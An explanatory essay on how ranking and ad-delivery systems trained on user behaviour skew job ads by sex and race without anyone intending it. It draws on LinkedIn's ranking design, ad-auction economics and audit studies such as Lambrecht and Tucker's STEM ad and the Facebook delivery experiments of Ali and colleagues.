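# How systems that learn from user behaviour can discriminate without anyone intending it

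## How platforms learn from behaviour, and what bias without intent means

Job boards, social networks and advertising platforms hold far more material than any user could look through, so software chooses what each person sees and in what order. Most of that software learns from behavioural data, which records what people do on the service, such as the searches they run, the adverts they click, the jobs they apply for and the messages they answer. A statistical model uses these records to estimate what each user will do next, and the service puts the most promising items at the top.

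As a result, equally suitable people sometimes get unequal chances. Women might see fewer adverts for senior posts than men with the same experience, although no engineer wrote a rule about women and no employer asked for one. This is bias without intent, and it can arise from ordinary commercial aims and habits of clicking and applying. The path of a single job advert shows where it can arise.

### One job advert, from posting to application

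A company that posts an opening for a logistics manager on a large job site may pay to make it more prominent. The job site Indeed displays adverts according to what employers pay, how relevant the advert is and what people do on the site (*Terms of Service*, 2026). On LinkedIn, employers can set a budget for promoting a job. *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split* (Hermle and Martini, 2022) explains how LinkedIn measures the return on that budget in additional applicants.

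The site already holds data on the people who might see the advert. European Union law obliges LinkedIn to describe its profiling of users to regulators, and Deloitte's *Independent Accountant's Report* examined the description as it stood in January 2024. Members provide some of the data, such as job titles, education and skills. LinkedIn observes other data, such as which jobs they view, save and apply for, how long they spend on a post, how often they answer messages and the battery level of their device. It infers the rest, including a member's likely age and gender and a "Job Seeker Score", which draws on how many jobs the member viewed, clicked and applied to in the past week.

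*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn ranks jobs in two stages when a member searches for work. A fast first stage retrieves likely jobs from the whole index, and a small language model then scores the top 250. The model estimates how well each job matches the query by a standard that LinkedIn sets. It also makes five predictions about behaviour: whether the member will click, apply, shortlist the job or dismiss it, and whether the job will prove a "bad fit". According to *MixLM* (2025), a paper on the same search engine, the system has to score about 3.15 million items per second, which is far too many for people to review individually.

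Personal history makes the predictions better. Borisyuk and colleagues measured this with a standard statistic, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked job above a randomly chosen unclicked one, where random guessing would give 0.5. A model using only the query and the job reached 0.607. Fresher, better balanced data raised the figure to 0.616, adding the text of the member's profile raised it to 0.640, and adding a list of jobs the member had recently interacted with raised it to 0.653. These gains are modest, but on a service of that size they give a company good reason to keep using the history. Clicks also depend partly on where a job appears on the page. In a later version of the model, taking account of a job's rank raised the figure from 0.670 to 0.710.

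A job site is a two-sided platform, meaning that a match needs both the candidate and the employer to accept. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2021) models this as a sequence in which candidates browse ranked jobs and apply, then employers browse ranked applicants and respond. Recruiters can also search for candidates directly. LinkedIn's engineers wrote in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) that the ranking in these searches has to allow for the interest of both parties. LinkedIn offers recruiters a filter for people who seem likely to respond, which it builds partly from activity data. A member's past behaviour can therefore affect which recruiters see her as well as which jobs she sees.

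The system then logs each click, application and dismissal, and engineers train the next model on the log. In the design that Hermle and Martini describe, the system records an interaction only after a user has seen the advert. If a woman never saw the logistics job, the log contains no evidence of whether she would have wanted it.

### Three aims and one score

A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. On a job site, this might be applications per job shown. The objective stands in for the aims of three parties, none of which the site can feed into a model directly.

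The platform's owner wants revenue. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* reports that recruiting and job-seeking products brought in about 65% of LinkedIn's revenue in 2018. The owner can measure progress toward this aim by payments per click, or by the extra applicants an employer gets for an extra dollar.

Users want results that suit them, but nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so sites count clicks, applications and return visits. Borisyuk and colleagues report that LinkedIn's new search cut the rate of poor matches among the top ten results by 47%, which is a measure of the list's quality. They also report that daily active users rose by more than 1.2%, which is a measure of engagement, the user activity that a service measures and tries to increase.

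Employers want hires, which are rare and slow to arrive, while applications are plentiful and immediate. John Jersin, a former LinkedIn executive, says in MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* that most matching engines are designed to generate applications. When Indeed tested a feature that explains its recommendations to job seekers, started applications rose by 20%, while interviews and hires, which are closer to what employers want, rose by 13%.

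Each of these counts is a proxy: a measured feature that stands in for something else. How much goes missing in the substitution? Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, give a precise answer for applications. In their model a job seeker applies when a vacancy is attractive enough to clear a threshold, and the threshold rises as the chance of being hired falls, because failed applications cost effort and morale. Write Δ for the average margin by which a vacancy clears the threshold, p for the chance that an application succeeds and σ for the spread of individual tastes. The probability of applying depends only on Δ (relative to σ). The value of coming across the vacancy is

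p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)).

Two vacancies can have the same Δ even if one is for a very attractive job that applicants are unlikely to get and the other is for a less attractive job that they are three times as likely to get. People apply to both equally often, but the second is worth three times as much to them. A system that ranks vacancies by predicted applications scores them the same.

Bied and colleagues tested the idea in two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. Recommendations that approximated the best ranking for job seekers clearly beat the service's existing ones, which used either stated preferences or predicted hires. A ranking that drew on application behaviour came close to the approximated best ranking, and they call the remaining gap modest. This suggests that applications are a decent proxy for the average job seeker's interest. It is still unclear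 whether the proxy works equally well for every group, because an average can hide differences in how well it fits each group's habits.

The simplest way to join the aims in a single ranking score, the number by which a system orders items for a user, is to multiply. In LinkedIn's ad system, as *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains it, the basic calculation is:

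score = bid per click × predicted click rate × 1,000.

The result is the revenue LinkedIn can expect from showing the ad a thousand times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employer bids $2 a click, and the model predicts a click rate of 3% for one member and 2% for another. The ad then scores 60 for the first and 40 for the second. If the best rival ad scores 50 for both, the difference of one percentage point in predicted click rate means only the first member sees the job. The auction between advertisers also has other effects.

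LinkedIn's ranking model for job search has to balance relevance, engagement and what Borisyuk and colleagues call "marketplace health". When they trained the part that predicts behaviour, they gave clicks and applications a weight of 0.4 each, dismissals 0.1, and shortlisting and bad fits 0.05 each. In setting these weights, people decided which behaviour counts most, and this affects what the model learns to predict well. A separate formula orders the results. Neither the weights nor the ad formula contains a term for sex or race.

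### Why deleting sex or race is not enough

Sex, race, religion and age are protected characteristics, meaning the law forbids discrimination based on them. As a precaution, LinkedIn left name, age, gender and race out of its matching, but its engineers still found gendered patterns in the remaining behavioural data.

For example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally qualified for the logistics job. The site has recorded one habit, applying for posts a grade above one's own, which 600 of the men and 400 of the women have. A model that has learned that people with this habit apply more often will rank those 1,000 people first. The top half of the list will then be 60% male, even though the model has no data on anyone's sex.

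The habit alone is weak evidence about an individual, because the odds that someone who has it is a man are three to two. Several habits together are stronger evidence. If a person has five habits, each with the same 600-to-400 split and each unrelated to the others among men and among women, the odds that the person is a man are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to one, which is an 88% chance. Real habits overlap, so the evidence builds up more slowly than this, but a large platform records far more than five.

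A model can discriminate by sex without inferring anyone's sex, as long as a habit helps to predict the objective and one group has the habit more often. Platforms can also infer sex if they want to. The Data Protection Commission (2024), Ireland's privacy regulator, recorded that LinkedIn inferred traits such as gender or age from profiles, and drew further inferences from members' actions and those of similar members. Location can indicate race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. ZipRecruiter's chief executive told MIT Technology Review that its ranking ignores names but classifies people by 64 other types of information, including geography.

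Engineers could also delete the proxies, but those fields carry legitimate information too. A run of applications for logistics jobs may suggest a person's sex, but it is also the best available sign that the person wants a job in logistics. Deleting records of sex and race also makes it hard for a company to check how it treats different groups. The job site Indeed invites job seekers to state their race, gender, age and disability status so that it can evaluate its services.

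### Skew, unjustified disadvantage and intent

Arguments about biased platforms often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Suppose that half of the qualified members who could have seen the logistics advert are women, but 60% of those who did see it are men. This is a skew, a difference between the make-up of the people who could have been shown something and of those who were. Anyone with the right counts can establish a skew, but not its cause, from those counts alone. *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?* (2020) traces such outcomes to the data, the algorithm and the way people respond, using the example of a study of political news by Facebook's researchers. If liberal users had got their news from random people on the site, about 45% of the stories would have come from the other side politically. Among stories shared by their own friends, the figure was 24%, so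 most of the narrowing happened before the algorithm had any effect. Facebook's ranking then lowered the figure to 22%, and the users' own clicks lowered it to 21%.

Whether a skew is unjustified depends on the standard used. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper by LinkedIn researchers, uses equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates. By that standard, a skew that results from a necessary licence or degree is not unfair. An even split could be unfair if one group had most of the qualified people but got only half the places. Differences of interest are harder to judge. If women on average click less on logistics jobs, a platform can argue that showing women fewer of these jobs saves everyone time. But a woman who would have applied then loses her chance because of what other women did.

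A claim that someone intended the discrimination needs evidence about the people involved, such as what an advertiser selected, what a manager wrote, or what a test showed and who read the results.

The law makes roughly the same distinctions. Under Article 2 of the European Union's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably "on grounds of sex" than another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. According to the legal scholar Colm O'Cinneide, other EU directives define direct discrimination in essentially identical terms for race, disability and further grounds. None of these definitions mentions intention.

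The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under the approach described in Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), a worker bringing an impact claim shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical gap. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the much narrower view that such claims should reach only practices that show a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This is the department's opinion and not a court ruling, but it brings intent back into the one American category that had not required it. Other federal agencies are moving in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission has renounced disparate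 impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, approved the repeal of its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests and adverse impact (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026).

Bias "without intent" can involve ignorance, indifference or knowing tolerance. A company is ignorant if it has never compared results for men and women and has had no particular reason to. It is indifferent if there are warning signs and nobody looks into them. It knowingly tolerates the bias if someone has measured the gap and the company keeps the model anyway, perhaps because correcting it would reduce applications. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases by their results, because the same model produces the same skew in each. They would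 need internal records showing when the company compared the results, what it found, and what it did next.

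## How competition between advertisers changes who sees a job ad

An employer can ask a platform to show a job ad to both men and women, bid the same amount for a click from either, and still reach many more men. This can happen when other companies, most of them not advertising jobs, bid more for the same women. Ad delivery, the platform's choice of who in the advertiser's chosen audience sees the ad, can therefore be skewed even when men and women are equally interested in the job.

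### From bid to price

When Facebook or Instagram has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction. According to an Instagram help page, the system gathers the ads whose advertisers chose an audience that includes the user, gives each ad a "total value score", and shows the one with the highest score.

The score has three parts. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to produce that result. The model can use the user's activity both on and off Meta's services, which include Facebook and Instagram. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational.

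According to Facebook's developer page *Bidding Overview*, the platform combines the bid and the predicted chance of a result into an "effective bid", much as LinkedIn's ad system does. A higher bidder can therefore lose to a rival whose ad seems more likely to get a click. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that platforms also avoid showing one advertiser's ads to the same person in quick succession and try to spread each budget over time, and that they document little of how they do this.

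The winner usually pays less than it bid. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, report that Facebook used a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which winners pay for the value that their winning takes away from the other bidders. With a single space for sale, as *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* shows, this reduces to a second-price auction: the highest bidder wins and pays what the runner-up was willing to pay. When advertisers pay by the click, the price has to allow for the two ads' different click rates. *Efficient Advert Assignment* (2014) gives it as:

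price per click = (best rival's bid per click × rival's click rate) ÷ winner's click rate.

The winner's own bid doesn't appear in this formula. It helps to decide whether the ad wins, and the competition sets the price.

An employer advertising a job competes with everyone else who wants to reach the same person, including shops and phone companies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example with two advertisers, one seeking both men and women and the other only women. Both bid in the auctions to reach women, which makes those auctions more expensive to win. If the first advertiser bids the same for everyone, it loses more of the auctions for women and shows its ad mostly to men.

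### A neutral ad in 191 countries

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). The researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its Facebook ad showed a picture representing those fields and the words "Information about STEM careers". They ran the ad as a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, each time targeting both men and women over 18.

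The website bid up to 20 cents a click. At the end of each day it paused any campaign that had passed 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries, mostly richer ones, the ad had not reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its bid there to at most 60 cents.

Men received 2.53 million views of the ad, 28% more than the 1.98 million women received. The gap was widest between the ages of 35 and 44, where men received 45% more views, and narrowest between 18 and 24, at 15%. Women who saw the ad also tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was larger than the gap in views. Yet women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men in every age group, with an average of 0.167% against 0.131%.

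Those click rates are evidence against the simplest explanation, which is that the software had correctly learned that women rarely click on such ads. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on the ad, and found no significant difference between the sexes. There was also no shortage of women on Facebook, where they made up 54% of American users. The pool of Americans interested in science or engineering included 33 million women and 26 million men.

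Another possibility is that Facebook tries to get the same number of clicks from each group, and so shows an ad less to people who click more. Lambrecht and Tucker dismissed this because clicks varied widely between age groups. The evidence against it is weaker when comparing the sexes, since men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times. But Lambrecht and Tucker had no evidence that Facebook follows such a policy, or that it would earn more by doing so.

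The software might also have absorbed prejudice from earlier campaigns in countries where women have fewer opportunities. To test this, Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank data on women's employment, girls' schooling, legal and social equality, and national income. None of these made a significant difference to the gap between the numbers of men and women reached. When they counted views instead, the gap was wider in countries where more women work and narrower in those where more girls attend secondary school. These two results are hard to explain as a single pattern of prejudice. The test was rough, however, because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the researchers treated countries without data as scoring below the middle.

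A more serious difficulty with the click rates is that nobody assigned people at random to see the ad, which is why Lambrecht and Tucker call their study a field test and not an experiment. The platform chose the viewers. If auctions for women were harder to win, the ad would have won mainly those for women whom the model rated especially likely to click, and that alone would raise the women's click rate. The auction also depends on the model's predicted click rate. If the model wrongly predicted that women would ignore a science ad, the platform would have shown it to fewer of them, even if those who saw it clicked often. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against an accurate prediction of low interest among women than against a mistaken one.

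### Equal prices and unequal competition

Lambrecht and Tucker's own explanation is that women cost more to reach. This could be true even though the website paid almost the same average price for a man's click ($0.12086) as for a woman's ($0.12087), because those averages include only the auctions that the ad won. If the ad lost more of the auctions for women, the averages would not reflect those losses.

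An invented market shows how this can happen. Suppose the advertiser bids $0.20 a click for everyone, and the model predicts the click rates that Lambrecht and Tucker observed. A thousand views by men produce 1.31 clicks, worth $0.262 to the advertiser, and a thousand views by women produce 1.67 clicks, worth $0.334. The example ignores quality scores and assumes that the best rival bid for a thousand views is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $0.50 for men, and between zero and $0.90 for women.

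The ad wins an auction when it outbids every rival. It wins 52% of the auctions to reach men (0.262 ÷ 0.50) and 37% of the auctions to reach women (0.334 ÷ 0.90). With equal numbers of auctions for each sex, 59% of the views go to men, although women are more likely to click and the ad is worth more when they see it.

When the ad wins an auction, the employer pays the rival's bid, which on average is half the employer's own. That comes to $0.131 per thousand views by men and $0.167 per thousand views by women. Those views produce 1.31 and 1.67 clicks respectively, so the employer pays 10 cents a click for both groups and would find no sign of unequal treatment in the bill.

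To measure the competition, Lambrecht and Tucker needed data that included the auctions they had lost, so they collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each age group and sex in each country. The recommended bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. An advertiser would not normally have noticed the difference, because Facebook showed one average for the whole chosen audience.

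The extra cost was largest for women aged 25 to 44, which fits the wide gap in views at those ages. The match is poorer among older users. At ages 45 to 54, the estimated extra cost was only about 3 cents, yet men still received 37% more views.

Other advertisers pay more to reach women, perhaps simply because those ads bring in more sales. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also examined a retailer that ran matching campaigns for men and women, selling goods such as picture frames and coat racks. Women who clicked on the ads were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping carts.

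The economist Gary Becker argued that competition would tend to limit discrimination, because an employer willing to hire people whom others reject can hire them for less. The ad auction reverses this incentive. The people who miss out cost more to reach, so an advertiser trying to save money shows them fewer ads.

The price evidence is indirect. Recommended bids are the platform's advice, produced by a method that outsiders could not inspect, and Lambrecht and Tucker call their conclusion about rival bidders suggestive. The data date from 2016, and Facebook later changed its reporting, which makes them hard to collect again. The company's response lends the explanation some support. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president of ads, said that a campaign may reach more of one sex because of how people respond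 and because of "the demand from other advertisers to reach the same audience".

### The same ad on other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the campaign on three more services, this time only in the United States and spending less than $200 on each. The ad got more views from men than from women on all three.

| Service | Views by women | Views by men | Click rate, women and men | Cost per click, women and men |
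|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | 0.167% and 0.131% | $0.12 and $0.12 |
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% and 0.97% | $0.20 and $0.19 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% and 0.59% | $1.74 and $0.95 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | not reported by sex | not reported by sex |

The Google result is the closest to the original, because the ad got fewer views from women than from men even though women clicked at a much higher rate. However, Google required the campaign to choose keywords, such as "engineering careers", and these may have placed the ad on pages that more men visit. On Instagram, men were more likely to click, so predicted interest could explain part of the very large gap. Twitter's reports did not include the figures needed to separate interest from competition. The repeats make it unlikely that the skew was specific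 to Facebook, but they are weaker evidence about whether it has the same cause on every platform.

### What a larger budget buys

If women are more expensive to reach, an advertiser with more money should reach a larger share of them. Ali and colleagues tested this on Facebook by running the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. They ran several copies at each budget. They did this once with all American users as the audience and once with users they selected through randomly generated phone numbers.

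The audience went from more than 55% male at the lowest budgets to less than 45% male at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 for all American users and −0.73 for the phone-number audiences, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. This is stronger causal evidence than the STEM campaign offers, because the researchers changed the budget and kept the ad the same. The male majority at low budgets makes sense because a small advertiser can afford only the cheaper views, which are more often views by men.

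Tucker, however, had expected that spending more would show the ad to more women without changing their share of the audience, Scientific American reported. The invented market above shows how both claims could be right. Raising the bid from 20 cents to 38 cents a click wins more auctions for both sexes in the same proportion, so men still receive 59% of the views. The ad is then winning every auction for men, so a higher bid can only add views by women. At 54 cents it wins every auction for both sexes, and the skew disappears. Whether spending more reduces the skew therefore depends on how close the advertiser already is to buying all the cheaper views.

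*Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) reports the same tendency in a simulation. When clicks by women cost 10% more on average, bidding equally for both sexes always reached more men, and the gap was largest when budgets were small. This is a problem for small employers, who can least afford to correct a skew they may not know about.

Competition between advertisers can't fully explain who sees a job ad. In other experiments, Ali and colleagues ran different job ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all the ads faced the same competition. The ads still reached very different groups of people.

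### Why the code would not show it, and why the platform refused a separate campaign

When Lambrecht and Tucker were writing, regulators and politicians, including Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, were calling for platforms to publish their algorithms. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publication would not have helped in this case, because a reader of the code would have found a program that tries to keep advertisers' costs down. In the invented market, the program only multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate and awards the view to the highest result, using the same procedure for men and women. The inequality comes from the rivals' bids, which arrive while the program is running. An investigator would need records of the auctions, including those the job ad lost, broken down by the user's sex.

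A simple remedy would be to run separate campaigns for men and women, and give the women's campaign enough money to reach as many people as the men's. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the STEM ad, but Facebook refused to approve it because the platform did not allow employment ads that excluded either sex, citing the federal law against job discrimination. A rule meant to stop employers from hiding jobs from women therefore also stopped an advertiser from making sure that women saw one. Shops could still aim their own ads at women and push up the price of reaching them.

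*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* recounts that, after a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta stopped letting advertisers of jobs and similar opportunities select people by sex or age. The same work mentions another remedy, adjusting the bid according to the viewer's sex, but an employer who can't select by sex has no obvious way to do this. Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that platforms themselves offer to distribute an ad evenly.

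Advertisers can still change what the ad says. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias?*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2024) tested ads aimed at teenagers on a social network. They found that a message addressed to one sex tended to reduce the skew, but the platform then showed the ad less overall.

### Later measurements

In *STEM and teens*, an earlier paper from the same French group, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2018) argue against the price explanation. They advertised a computer science school to pupils at 101 high schools in March 2017, with a budget of €2 a day for each school. Girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average. Because showing the ad to girls and boys cost the same, the researchers concluded that the cause was a biased algorithm and not the market. If that conclusion rests on the prices that the school paid, it doesn't follow, because the advertiser in the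 invented market also pays the same for both sexes, and women there see the ad less only because of competition.

For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that was using Google search ads to promote a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted men and women to see the ads equally often. For 31 weeks in 2024, it ran two campaigns that differed only in their instructions to Google. In the first, it asked for as many clicks as possible. In the second, it asked for visitors who went on to use the site's resources. Men accounted for 55% of views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second, counting only users whose sex Google had inferred.

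In early 2025, nearly a decade after the STEM test and on a different platform, Corpus and Koenecke split their budget equally between campaigns for men and campaigns for women. Facebook had refused to let Lambrecht and Tucker do this. In the clicks version, men still received 52.2% of the views for 49.9% of the spending, so a view by a woman cost about 10% more than a view by a man.

The study doesn't isolate competition as the cause. Google charges by the click, so the cost of a view depends on how often people click as well as on what rivals bid. In the original clicks campaign, men also clicked at a higher rate, which could have led the software to favour them regardless of rivals' bids. The study also covers only one advertiser in one state, and its ad was similar to a job ad but not actually one.

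A much larger study, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 110,000 political ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Men accounted for 54.1% of the views. Among ads that did not target either sex, the gap between men's and women's shares of the views was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties than for others, after the researchers allowed for competition on the platform, the ads' content and their age targeting. Comparing existing ads can't prove what caused this difference, but competition, as they measured it, did not fully explain it. The platform's predictions about which users will respond to which ads may have contributed.

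## How predictions of interest steer job ads by sex and race

In experiments that Ali and colleagues published in 2019, different job ads that ran side by side reached very different people, even though they faced the same competition from other advertisers. The most likely cause was Facebook's prediction of who would respond to each ad. That prediction depends on the ad's content, especially its picture, and Facebook makes it before anyone has reacted to the ad.

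### Predicting interest in an ad nobody has seen

A new ad has no clicks yet, but the platform has records of how people responded to many earlier ads. Facebook has not published its method in detail, but the experiments suggest it works roughly like this. Software turns the ad's picture and words into numbers that represent what they contain, such as trees, machinery or a face. A model trained on past ads then estimates how likely each user is to click on an ad with those features, based on what that user and similar users have clicked before.

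If earlier ads showing forests and machinery drew more clicks from men than from women, a new ad for lumber jobs will enter its first auctions with a higher score for men, and may lose most of the auctions to be shown to women.

To find out which part of an ad most affects who sees it, Ali and colleagues started with ads for products, partly to avoid distributing real job ads unfairly. They advertised bodybuilding and cosmetics to American adults of both sexes, at the same time and with the same budget. On average, more than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women.

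The researchers then stripped both ads down to a blank picture and a link, one to bodybuilding.com and the other to elle.com. The bodybuilding ad's audience was now 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought the large skew back. When the researchers swapped the two pictures, the skew shrank. The ad with the cosmetics text and the bodybuilding picture came closest to an even split between men and women.

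In another run, they left the original ads up for six and a half hours before swapping the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so Facebook was probably not reacting to a change in users' behaviour.

The most telling test used pictures that people could not see. Ali and colleagues chose ten pictures, five stereotypically of interest to men and five to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. They aimed ads at themselves to confirm that users would see these copies as white squares. They then ran the originals, the copies and five truly blank images with identical text and links.

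When the ads were targeted at all American users, those with masculine pictures reached an audience about 60% male and those with feminine pictures one about 45% male, whether or not people could see the pictures. In a smaller target audience, built from random phone numbers, the gap was only about four percentage points but still statistically significant. Nobody could have responded to a picture they couldn't see, so software must have analysed the image files and used the result to choose who was shown the ads. The researchers could not tell what the software detected in the pictures or how it weighed them.

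The people pictured in an ad also affect who sees it. In 2022 Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues showed that Facebook delivered ads picturing a Black person more to Black users, ads picturing children more to women, and ads picturing teenage girls more to middle-aged men. An employer who picks a stock photo for a job ad may therefore be narrowing the ad's audience without knowing it.

### Eleven jobs and one audience

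Ali and colleagues next advertised eleven kinds of work, including artificial intelligence developer, doctor, janitor, lumberjack and taxi driver. Each ad linked to real job listings. For each job they used five photos, one each of a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, and one with no people. The ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. The audience for janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

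The eleven job ads differed only in their content and links, so if women were simply more expensive to reach, all the ads would have lost about the same proportion of women from their audiences.

Facebook reported the sex of each ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used location as a proxy. North Carolina's public voter records give each voter's name, address and race. The researchers divided the state's main media markets into two sets. They uploaded the details of about 900,000 white voters from the first set, which included Raleigh, and about 892,000 Black voters from the second, which included Charlotte. Facebook matched these details to its users. The researchers then counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They could not infer the race of the roughly 10% of viewers who were outside these markets.

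This method makes the job ads' racial figures less certain than their figures for sex. All the job ads used the same list, so the white viewers were always in one part of the state and the Black viewers in another. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, regardless of race, the result would look like a racial skew.

The researchers dealt with this problem in a set of housing ads by running each ad twice, with the places reversed the second time. Differences by race remained. Ads for cheap houses to buy reached an estimated audience that was 49% white, compared with 27% for luxury rentals. There was little skew by sex. A plain ad linking to Google that ran alongside them also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, even though the lists were balanced. One group may use Facebook more or cost less to reach, so an uneven audience is not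 by itself evidence of skewed prediction. The evidence is the difference between ads that ran side by side.

These experiments show how Facebook delivered one set of ads. Another employer's lumber ad, with a different picture, might have reached a different audience.

### Similar jobs at different companies

A platform could reply that more men than women have worked in lumber, and that more men want to, so the model has found the people most likely to be qualified and interested, which is what the employer paid for. The difference in experience matters in American law, which lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires.

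Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that accounts for qualifications. They chose pairs of similar jobs at companies, or in industries, that employ very different proportions of women. A delivery driver needs much the same skills at Domino's, a pizza chain, as at Instacart, a grocery service. If the model used only qualifications, the two ads should reach about the same share of women. If it had learned from who already works for each company, or who usually responds to its ads, each ad's audience should resemble that company's existing staff.

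In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn at the same time, and repeated the test with three separate audiences. They spent up to $50 on each ad and used neutral pictures of company logos or offices. They asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the ad, as an employer seeking applicants probably would.

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
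|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) | 3 of 3 trials | None |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) | 3 of 3 trials | None |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers) | 3 of 3 trials | 1 of 3 trials, barely |

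On Facebook, the ads' audiences skewed in the same direction as the employers' workforces. The Instacart ad reached a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, and the Netflix ad a larger share than the Nvidia ad. Only one result on LinkedIn was statistically significant, and only barely, and the paper contradicts itself about which employer's ad reached more women.

The LinkedIn tests could have missed a small skew. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers again inferred it from location, but LinkedIn hid the location when two or fewer people in a county had seen an ad. In the one audience for which Imana and colleagues give full counts, this left between 31% and 44% of the views unclassified. Women made up 49% of the classified views of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. With samples of that size, a gap needs to be about 6.5 points to be statistically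 significant. But the other pairs in that audience do not suggest a consistent hidden skew. Both software ads reached audiences that were about 53% female, and the car dealer's ad reached a larger share of women than the jeweller's.

The employer's request for people likely to respond could have caused the skew, so the researchers repeated the Facebook tests with a different objective, asking the platform to show each ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three trials for each type of job still showed a significant skew. The test with transparent pictures had also used this objective. Facebook can still select an audience by predicted interest when an employer asks only for a large one.

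Running the ads in pairs rules out several explanations. Both ads in a pair had the same target audience and ran while the same people were online and the same rivals were bidding. Any difference in qualifications between the men and women in the audience should have affected both ads equally, as long as the jobs need similar skills. That assumption is easier to accept for two delivery jobs than for selling cars and selling jewellery.

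Equally qualified people may differ in what interests them. For example, women might be more likely than men to shop with Instacart, and so more likely to click on its job ads. Facebook's prediction could then be accurate even though the skew would have nothing to do with who can do the work. The test also measures only the difference between two ads' audiences. If Facebook had shown the ads for both driver jobs to audiences that were 70% male, the test would have detected no skew.

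Even an accurate prediction about a group makes it harder for its members to see ads aimed at other people. Ali and colleagues compare Facebook with newspapers and television, where someone curious about those ads can pick up a different paper or change the channel. A woman who wants to work at a lumber yard can't easily find out that Facebook has predicted she isn't interested, and no setting lets her correct that prediction.

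### Global Witness's tests in six countries

Imana and colleagues note that AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, replicated the Facebook findings with European users in 2020. The best-known tests outside the United States came from Global Witness, a campaign group that placed real job adverts on Facebook in Britain. It published its findings in September 2021, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021).

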